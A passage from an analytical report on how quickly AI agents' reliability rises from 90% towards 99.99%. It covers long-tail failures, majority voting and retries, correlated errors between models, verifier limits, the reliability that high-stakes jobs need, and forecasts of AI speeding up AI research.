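The premise that slow kinds stay slow is the weakest of the three. METR lists three public tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 never completed. Its successor, Opus 4.6, completed one of them in every run, another in 83% of runs and the third in none. So hard cases can go from near-certain failure to near-certain success in one generation, although three tasks are too few to show how often this happens.

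A new method can also remove one class of failure and leave another. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) examined why AI agents failed at security tests. Better tools would resolve 68% of failures on tasks of one to three steps, a gain of 0.49 nines. On chains of five to ten steps, they would resolve only 21%, a gain of 0.10 nines. An engineer who measured only the short tasks would greatly overestimate the benefit on long chains.

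If rare cases in real tasks share rules, learning one rule could fix many of them together. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes artificial data built from layers of shared rules. A network's performance on this data improves sharply once it has seen enough examples to detect the rules, giving an S-shaped learning curve.

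Some evidence suggests that failures recur in recognisable kinds. In *DeepEdu-F* (2026), an AI agent failed 142 of 500 tasks while it was learning from its mistakes. An automatic measure of similarity matched 115 of these failures to a later one. The other 27 include the last failure of each recurring kind, so at most 5.4% of tasks ended in a one-off failure. Fixing all the recurring kinds would therefore add at least 0.72 nines of reliability. Most of the remaining failures would then be one-offs, as one would expect from the long-tail argument.

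Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, doubts that fixes will work so well for self-driving cars, because there are too many rare combinations of ordinary things and retraining on a known problem sometimes fails. Koopman cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. Companies use remote human assistants for situations the cars can't handle. But Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in training and counts every mistake made without an equipment fault as an edge case, so no observation could show that a mistake was a random slip.

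### Harder work for better agents

The tail can also grow as agents improve. Koopman points out that robotaxis meet more rare cases as companies send more cars to more cities. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem in engineering, where a team adopts software to make a product more reliable but is then tempted to use the software's flexibility to build a more complicated product.

In the two-speed example, doubling the share of slow tasks from 10% to 20% would delay the second nine by three years. If the share doubled every three years, the overall failure rate would stay close to 5% until slow tasks made up all the work, about ten years after the start. The growing share of slow tasks would delay the day when users could stop checking the agent's work, even though it would not lengthen the time per nine on a fixed set of tasks.

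### Telling a long tail from slips and an error floor

Faulty test questions are one cause of an error floor, and forgetting is another. In Novikov's model, a learner that is 99 times as likely to master a situation as to forget it levels off at 99% success. A company could face the same problem if each new version of its agent failed at some tasks that the old version did correctly.

The table shows what each explanation predicts.

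| Observation | Long tail | Random slips | Error floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model retries a failed task | Usually fails again | Usually succeeds | Fails again if the task is faulty |
| Newer models try the failed tasks | Improve more slowly than on other tasks | Improve about as fast as on other tasks | Show no lasting improvement |
| Testers add many more tasks | New kinds of failure keep appearing | Failures follow no clear pattern | The same causes recur |
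| Overall failure rate over several years | Keeps falling, but more slowly | Can fall at a steady pace | Levels off |

The overall failure rate is the least useful of these, because very different causes can produce the same curve. Novikov shows that differences between learners, in how often situations occur, and in how fast errors shrink can each produce a power law.

A better test is to save the tasks that one model fails and run later models on them several times each. Researchers would need to pick the tasks from one set of runs and measure the original model's failure rate on a separate set. Otherwise, tasks that it failed by bad luck would exaggerate the later models' improvement. METR already has enough repeated runs of many models on the same tasks to check whether reliability improves more slowly on the hardest ones, at least below 99%.

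## Can repeated attempts and voting add nines without a better model?

A company can make an agent more reliable without a better model by running it several times on each task and taking the most common answer, or by retrying until an answer passes a check. If errors are independent, this adds nines quickly. But agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, and in most tests so far, using several times as much computing has added at most a few tenths of a nine.

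### Voting when errors are independent

Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time, independently on each run, and every failed run gives the same wrong answer. A majority vote over three runs is wrong if at least two fail, which happens 2.8% of the time. With five runs the vote is wrong 0.86% of the time, and with nine runs 0.09%, so voting over nine runs raises reliability from one nine to three.

If a single run fails with probability f, every two extra votes multiply the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 4f(1 − f), which is 0.36 when f is 10%. The failure rate therefore falls exponentially with the number of votes, and each additional nine takes about the same number of extra runs.

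| Failure rate of one run | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes | Extra votes per further nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% | 113 |
| 20% | 10% | 5.8% | 2.0% | 10 |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% | 0.09% | 4.5 |
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% | 0.000001% | 1.4 |

A weak agent needs far more runs than a strong one to add a nine by voting. Voting works better than the table shows if wrong answers vary from run to run, because the right answer then only has to be the most common one.

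### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest demonstration. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

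MAKER calls the model separately for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the new position. MAKER keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and has only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

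Requiring a lead of k votes raises the odds of failure to the power k, so each extra vote of lead adds the same number of nines. OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 mini got roughly one move in a thousand wrong, so it had practically no chance of getting all million moves of the puzzle right. With a lead of three votes, the odds of a wrong move drop to about one in a billion, and the odds of any mistake in the whole puzzle to about one in a thousand.

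The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total cost grows as s × log s. At this error rate, a task a thousand times as long would need a lead of four votes and cost about 1,300 times as much. But the cost stays this low only if each call covers a single step. If a call covered many steps, two answers would agree only if they matched at every step, and the cost would rise exponentially with the number of steps per call. At 10,000 steps per call, the formula gives a cost more than 10,000 times higher than at one step per call.

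Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The strategy in the prompt makes every move about equally easy, and the model needs almost no information about earlier moves. Each move also has exactly one right answer, so a program can check whether two votes agree. MAKER discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were wrong more often and tended to be wrong on the same moves.

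Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting. In the samples Meyerson and colleagues published, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and chose an illegal move. It happened to write the resulting position in two different ways, which split the votes for that move between two answers.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried similar voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places along a line. With 14 pieces in each block, voting raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 36% to 100%. With 15 pieces, which takes only 255 moves, voting never succeeded. More votes on the same question would not have helped, because on a few moves the model was wrong more than half the time and kept giving the same wrong answer. Pushkin and Abbé restored the success rate to 100% by having the model predict eight moves ahead at the difficult points and combining predictions that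 started from different positions.

### Errors that every run repeats

Now suppose that the agent with the 10% failure rate always fails the same 2% of tasks in the same way, and that its other failures are independent. Three votes lower the failure rate to 3.9%, five to 2.5% and nine to 2.03%, but no number of votes can lower it below 2%.

Tasks that the agent sometimes gets right can also contribute to this floor. If the agent gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, voting makes failure more likely. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of a set of hard science problems for this reason. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that shared causes of error merely slow the gains from voting if they never make a wrong majority more likely than a right one. Otherwise, they can set a floor.

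The CoworkerBench results suggest that voting might add little to the reliability of current agents. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 68.2% of its runs, and its pass@3 and pass^3 scores imply that it passed at least two runs out of three on 70.6% of tasks. Deciding each task by majority vote would therefore have gained it 0.03 nines. Claude Fable 5.2 would have dropped from 57.3% to 54.9%. This calculation is somewhat pessimistic, since it treats all failures on a task as votes for the same wrong answer. However, an employer can't rerun a working day to collect more votes after the agent has made a customer an offer.

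Voting did a little better on mathematics problems. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) sampled eight answers per problem from eight open-weight models. On a set of 500 problems, voting removed about a quarter of the errors, a gain of 0.12 nines for eight times the computing. Althoubi also tried seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, but none reliably beat a plain vote.

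Althoubi's experiment also suggests how this might change as models improve. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can run with reasoning switched on or off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, which made the errors harder to outvote. For the larger model on the 500 problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. But with reasoning on, the share of problems that the models usually got wrong also fell by a factor of 2.7, which lowered the floor.

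### Votes from different models

Using several models should make errors more independent. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with largely different moves in their puzzle. On broader tests, though, models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

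For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. If φ is the average correlation between the models' errors, n models are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

independent votes. With φ at 0.39, the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of equally similar models would be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time. Its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time, and independent votes would have been right about 94% of the time. The test is an unfavourable one for voting, since people themselves disagree about many of the sentences.

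Agreement between models is still useful for deciding which answers to trust. The nine models were unanimous on about a third of the questions, and right on 90.9% of those. A company that accepted only unanimous answers and sent the rest to its staff would gain about half a nine of reliability on the questions it automated.

If every model is wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can succeed. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often this happens in pools of up to 67 models. All of them failed on 5.2% of mathematics problems, 7.9% of coding tasks and 12.7% of open-ended science questions, which limits any such method to 1.3, 1.1 and 0.9 nines respectively. The mathematics figure rests on only 17 problems, and faulty answer keys may account for some of them.

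Voting often falls well short of this limit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Mixing models can still be better than asking one model repeatedly. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), consensus between different models beat repeated votes from a single model by 8.3 percentage points on olympiad problems.

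### When a check can recognise the right answer

If a program can reliably recognise a correct result, an agent needs to succeed only once in k attempts, so pass@k is the relevant measure. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a small Llama model solved 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems at least once in 100 attempts, and 98.44% in 10,000. With a perfect check, using 100 times the computing therefore added a full nine. When voting or a scoring model had to pick the answer, the same increase in attempts raised the success rate only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

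If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p = 10%, every 22 attempts add a nine. Over many problems, though, later nines take many more attempts, even with a perfect check, because there are a few problems the model almost never solves. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* proves that if the density of problems with p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the average failure rate after k attempts eventually falls as k^(−b).

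For example, if p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). Reaching 90% then takes 9 attempts, 99% takes 99 and 99.9% takes 999. If p were at least 10% for every problem, the failure rate would fall exponentially instead. A company can therefore use the spread of single-attempt success rates to estimate how many attempts later nines will take. On simulated data, this method took 100 to 10,000 times less computing than extrapolating from the average.

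Many checks also let some wrong answers through, as *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out about the tests that programmers write for code. Suppose a check accepts every right answer and a share e of wrong ones, and the agent retries until something passes. The odds that the accepted answer is wrong are then

e × (1 − p)/p.

A check that lets through one wrong answer in ten adds about one nine. More retries add nothing further, so the next nine requires a better check. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the code that passed a benchmark's tests, which suggests that checks often let through a large share of wrong answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) advises measuring a check's error rate again whenever the model changes. A new model may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

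Agents are not yet good at checking their own work. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested agents on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. With four runs instead of one, the share of tasks solved at least once rose by about half, but the agents often couldn't tell which run had succeeded. Majority votes and pairwise comparisons didn't reliably identify it either, and extra runs sometimes made the final choice worse. GPT-5, used as an outside judge, was generally worse at judging the runs than the agents themselves.

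Models trained specifically to check code do better. In *SWE-World* (2026), one such model chose among eight attempts at each software task and raised the success rate from 55.0% to 68.2%. This gain of 0.15 nines required eight times as many runs, plus the computation to check them.

### How extra runs change the time per nine

A fixed number of votes or retries lets an agent reach a given reliability sooner, but it doesn't necessarily speed up progress after that. Suppose eight runs and a good check add 0.15 nines. METR's curve implies 15 to 20 months per nine, so this boost saves two or three months of waiting for better models. If the next model gets the same boost, the time per nine stays the same. It shortens only if the number of runs keeps increasing.

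The number of attempts needed to add a nine depends on how independent the errors are. With independent errors and a 10% failure rate, adding four or five votes each year would add a nine a year with no improvement in the model. If many problems are nearly impossible for the model, and the failure rate falls with the inverse square root of the number of attempts (b = 0.5), each nine takes 100 times as many attempts as the last. A company that made ten times as many attempts each year would then add a nine every two years. If every run makes the same mistake and no check catches it, extra runs can't help, and the failure rate from such mistakes falls only as fast as the models or the checks improve.

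Reliability could therefore come to depend little on the pace of new models, but only for work that people can divide into small steps with independent errors, or that a program can check. For their puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4.1 mini with voting would cost less than more advanced reasoning models. They leave open how much important work can be divided this way. Looking up the fare rules for an airline refund might be a suitable step, but working out who needs to approve an unusual request probably isn't.

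## What does each pattern imply for when AI can do high-stakes work?

If each further nine takes 14 to 24 months, as METR's curve implies at recent doubling times, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks of a fixed kind today will succeed on 99.99% of them in about three and a half to six years. It could take only about two years if AI research keeps speeding up, or never happen if the failure rate levels off above 0.01%. Whether a job needs 99.99% reliability depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone can catch it.

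### How many nines a job needs

Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's time-horizon research, thinks some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time (1.7 nines). He means tasks where reliability is critical and people can't easily verify the result.

A simple calculation gives thresholds of this kind. Suppose an employer pays $20 to check each result, the check catches every mistake, and an unnoticed mistake costs $1,000. Checking is worth the money until the failure rate drops below 2%. In general, the employer can stop checking when

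failure rate < cost of a check / cost of an unnoticed mistake.

If a mistake costs $200,000, the same $20 check is worthwhile until the agent reaches four nines. Each tenfold increase in the cost of a mistake requires one more nine, which takes another 14 to 24 months at METR's pace.

Safety engineers often work to stricter limits than 98%. The international standard IEC 61508 grades equipment that acts only in an emergency, such as a shutdown valve, by how often it fails when needed. The lowest of its four grades allows between one failure in 10 and one in 100, and the highest between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Rabanser and colleagues' estimate that unattended high-stakes work needs three to five nines is close to the upper grades. Under US and European guidance, any failure likely to destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Designers meet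 this limit by combining several less reliable systems that rarely fail together, so no single part needs nine nines.

Someone also has to show that the agent is reliable enough. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99.99% of the time, a hospital would need to see it complete about 30,000 representative tasks without a failure. At 100 tasks a day, that takes ten months, and a new version of the model could make the evidence outdated.

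### People as the yardstick

Individual people don't have four nines of reliability either. They slip on one trivial task in every 100 to 200, which works out to 2 to 2.3 nines. METR's 99.5% cap is based on that rate. Hospitals and airlines do better because colleagues check each other's work, and a second person who catches nine in ten mistakes adds a nine.

An agent with two nines could therefore take over one person's part in a checked process long before it could work alone, but only if its colleagues catch its mistakes as well as they catch each other's. A second agent may be a much less effective checker than a person, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

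People are far less reliable on long tasks than on short ones. The professionals METR paid succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Around the start of 2026, a reanalysis of METR's data defined a human-relative horizon, the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than those professionals. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours but beat the professionals on tasks of up to 4.5 hours. The human-relative horizon had doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 7 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. On an accelerating curve fitted to this trend, AI would overtake the professionals at every task length by about mid-2026. If people can do much better on long tasks than METR's professionals did, that date would move into 2027.

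Most of the extra speed comes from the shape of the curves. Human success falls slightly more slowly with task length than AI success does. If β is the model's slope and β_h is the human one, each doubling of the 50% horizon produces

β / (β − β_h)

doublings of the human-relative horizon. With slopes of about 0.8 and 0.6, that is four doublings, so a doubling time of seven months becomes one of less than two. As the slopes get closer, the horizon goes to infinity, even if the model has barely improved. Failures on easy tasks flatten a model's slope, so they can make its human-relative horizon longer.

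The human-relative horizon is an unstable measure. Claude Opus 4.5's came out at 444 billion minutes, but it would be 36 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. The reanalysis warns against taking the larger figure literally and calls for better human data, since METR's professionals had weak incentives. It also cautions that the case for an accelerating curve depends on which models the fit includes. An agent that matched people who succeed half the time would have only 0.3 nines of reliability, which is a low bar for high-stakes work.

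### From 90% to 99.99%

The table starts in December 2026 with an agent that succeeds at a fixed kind of task 90% of the time. If the best models have a 50% horizon of 40 hours, METR's curve implies a success rate of about 90% on tasks of one to three hours.

| Pattern | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, 14 months per nine | February 2028 | April 2029 | June 2030 |
| Steady, 24 months per nine | December 2028 | December 2030 | December 2032 |
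| Steady, 8 years per nine | December 2034 | December 2042 | December 2050 |
| Power law, work began 4 years before 90% | July 2028 | September 2030 | October 2033 |
| Power law, work began 1 year before 90% | July 2028 | August 2032 | March 2043 |
| Error floor of 0.5% | December 2028 | never | never |
| Accelerating, pace doubles every year | January 2028 | August 2028 | January 2029 |

The eight-year row uses the middle of Mertens and colleagues' estimate for office tasks. The last four rows start from 19 months, the middle of METR's range. Under both power laws, the next nine takes 19 months and later ones take longer. In the error-floor row, the part of the failure rate above 0.5% falls tenfold every 19 months. In the accelerating row, the agent initially gains one nine per 19 months, and that rate doubles every year.

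Apart from the office-task row, every pattern reaches 99% during 2028. An employer who needs two nines can therefore plan without knowing which pattern is right, as long as METR's current pace applies to their work. For an employer who needs four nines, it matters a great deal which pattern is right. The accelerating agent reaches 99.99% only about a month after the agent with the error floor reaches 99%.

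The starting point matters too, though less than the time per nine. At 14 to 24 months per nine, an agent that now succeeds 80% of the time needs another five to eight months to reach 90%, and one that succeeds half the time needs 13 to 23 months. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. At their recent pace, they would reach 90% around the start of 2028, which would make every date in the table about a year later. If Naam is right about how short the horizons inside AI companies are, agents have even further to go on longer tasks.

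### When AI speeds up AI research

The accelerating row depends on AI doing more and more of the work of improving AI. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

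AI could shorten the time per nine by helping researchers find better algorithms sooner. If failures follow a power law and effective computing now grows 15-fold a year, halving the time per nine requires 225-fold growth a year. If computing itself still grows fivefold, algorithms and data would have to supply a 45-fold gain each year instead of a threefold one, which is about three and a half times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

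Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a similar calculation and uses it to estimate how much AI is speeding up researchers. Researchers need computing to test their ideas, so algorithms improve less than twice as fast when researchers work twice as fast. If labour and experimental computing matter equally, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast requires researchers to work roughly four to nine times as fast. Each discovery also makes the next one harder to find. Cotra therefore thinks AI may already be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, and notes that staff informally report about twelvefold.

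The same reasoning makes repeated doublings difficult. If computing and algorithms contributed equally to progress at first, doubling the overall pace would require algorithms to improve three times as fast and researchers to work nine times as fast. Doubling it again would raise those multiples to seven and 49, even before counting the growing difficulty of new ideas. In the accelerating row, the pace doubles twice in the first two years, which is possible only if AI's help to researchers grows very quickly, though Cotra considers growing help the reasonable default and METR found no bottleneck that would stop it.

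The size of the current speed-up is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a one-time jump in progress with no other change in pace, but its internal models rule that out.

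METR's time horizons for public models suggest a smaller change. Their doubling time fell from 4.3 months in January to 3.6 in November, which shortens the time per nine by about a sixth. The 3.6-month figure already includes any speed-up from using AI to develop those models. Halving the time per nine because of METR's report on Anthropic would therefore count some of that speed-up twice.

Faster research may also do more for some kinds of work than for others. METR warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Much high-stakes work, such as deciding whether a patient can go home, is harder to grade.

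### What forecasters expect

New evidence led Cotra to raise a forecast sharply within two months. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. In November, Faisal reported a horizon of about a working week, which is well above Cotra's January median but short of the March forecast. Although the 50% horizon was growing rapidly, Opus 4.6 was still far from dependable on long work. Of the 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, it had solved 14 at least once but only four reliably.

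Cotra also suggested that agents might handle projects of any length once they can consistently complete tasks of about 80 hours, because managers can split most long projects into shorter pieces. Splitting a project shortens the horizon an agent needs, but the agent must then complete each piece more reliably than it would need to complete the whole. A year of work contains 25 such pieces. For a 90% chance that all 25 succeed, each must have a 99.6% chance of success (2.4 nines), unless another agent finds and repairs the failures. Cotra doubted that splitting projects would fully work, because people on a long project also benefit from understanding all of it.

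The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has published the most aggressive of the prominent forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo lowered his median estimate of the 80% time horizon this would take from three years to one because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. His median forecast was mid-2028, and Lifland's was mid-2030.

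An 80% success rate is demanding on year-long tasks, even though it sounds far too low for high-stakes work. On METR's curve, an agent that completes 80% of year-long tasks would complete 99.7% to 99.95% of one-hour tasks, or about 2.6 to 3.3 nines. If the 80% horizon is now 4 to 8 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a working year in mid-2029. It will get there earlier only if growth speeds up, and the existing data isn't enough to tell whether that will happen. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* projects a 125-year horizon between mid-2031 and late 2033 if growth is steadily exponential, and between mid-2028 and early 2032 on an accelerating curve that fits the data equally well.

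By August, the group had become less confident in time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said it was unclear what horizon would allow full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, a method that does not specify a failure rate.

The group then moved its dates earlier in response to METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4%. If companies don't deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the best human ones.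 They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The two milestones imply different levels of reliability. AI research can tolerate many failures, because a failed experiment usually wastes only time and computing. A company could therefore have superhuman AI researchers that are still too unreliable to be trusted with prescriptions. But AI that could do all white-collar work better than top experts would presumably make fewer serious mistakes than they do. The group forecasts that this could happen in about a year, before even the accelerating agent in the table reaches 99%.

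Other forecasters expect a longer wait. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Karpathy said in October 2025 that making agents work would take about a decade. Self-driving cars are the usual precedent for a long wait between a good demo and unsupervised use, and his account of Tesla implies 20 to 30 months per nine. At that rate, a decade would add four to six nines, enough to take an agent from 90% to at least 99.999% reliability. But he based his estimate partly on abilities that agents lacked at the time, such as learning continually from experience, so it can't be converted exactly into a number of nines.

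Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). For high-stakes work, their argument implies a further wait after the dates in the table, while hospitals run trials, regulators write rules and employers reorganise jobs. If those changes took three years, a six-year wait would become nine and a two-year wait would become five, so institutions would account for a larger share of the delay if the nines arrived faster.
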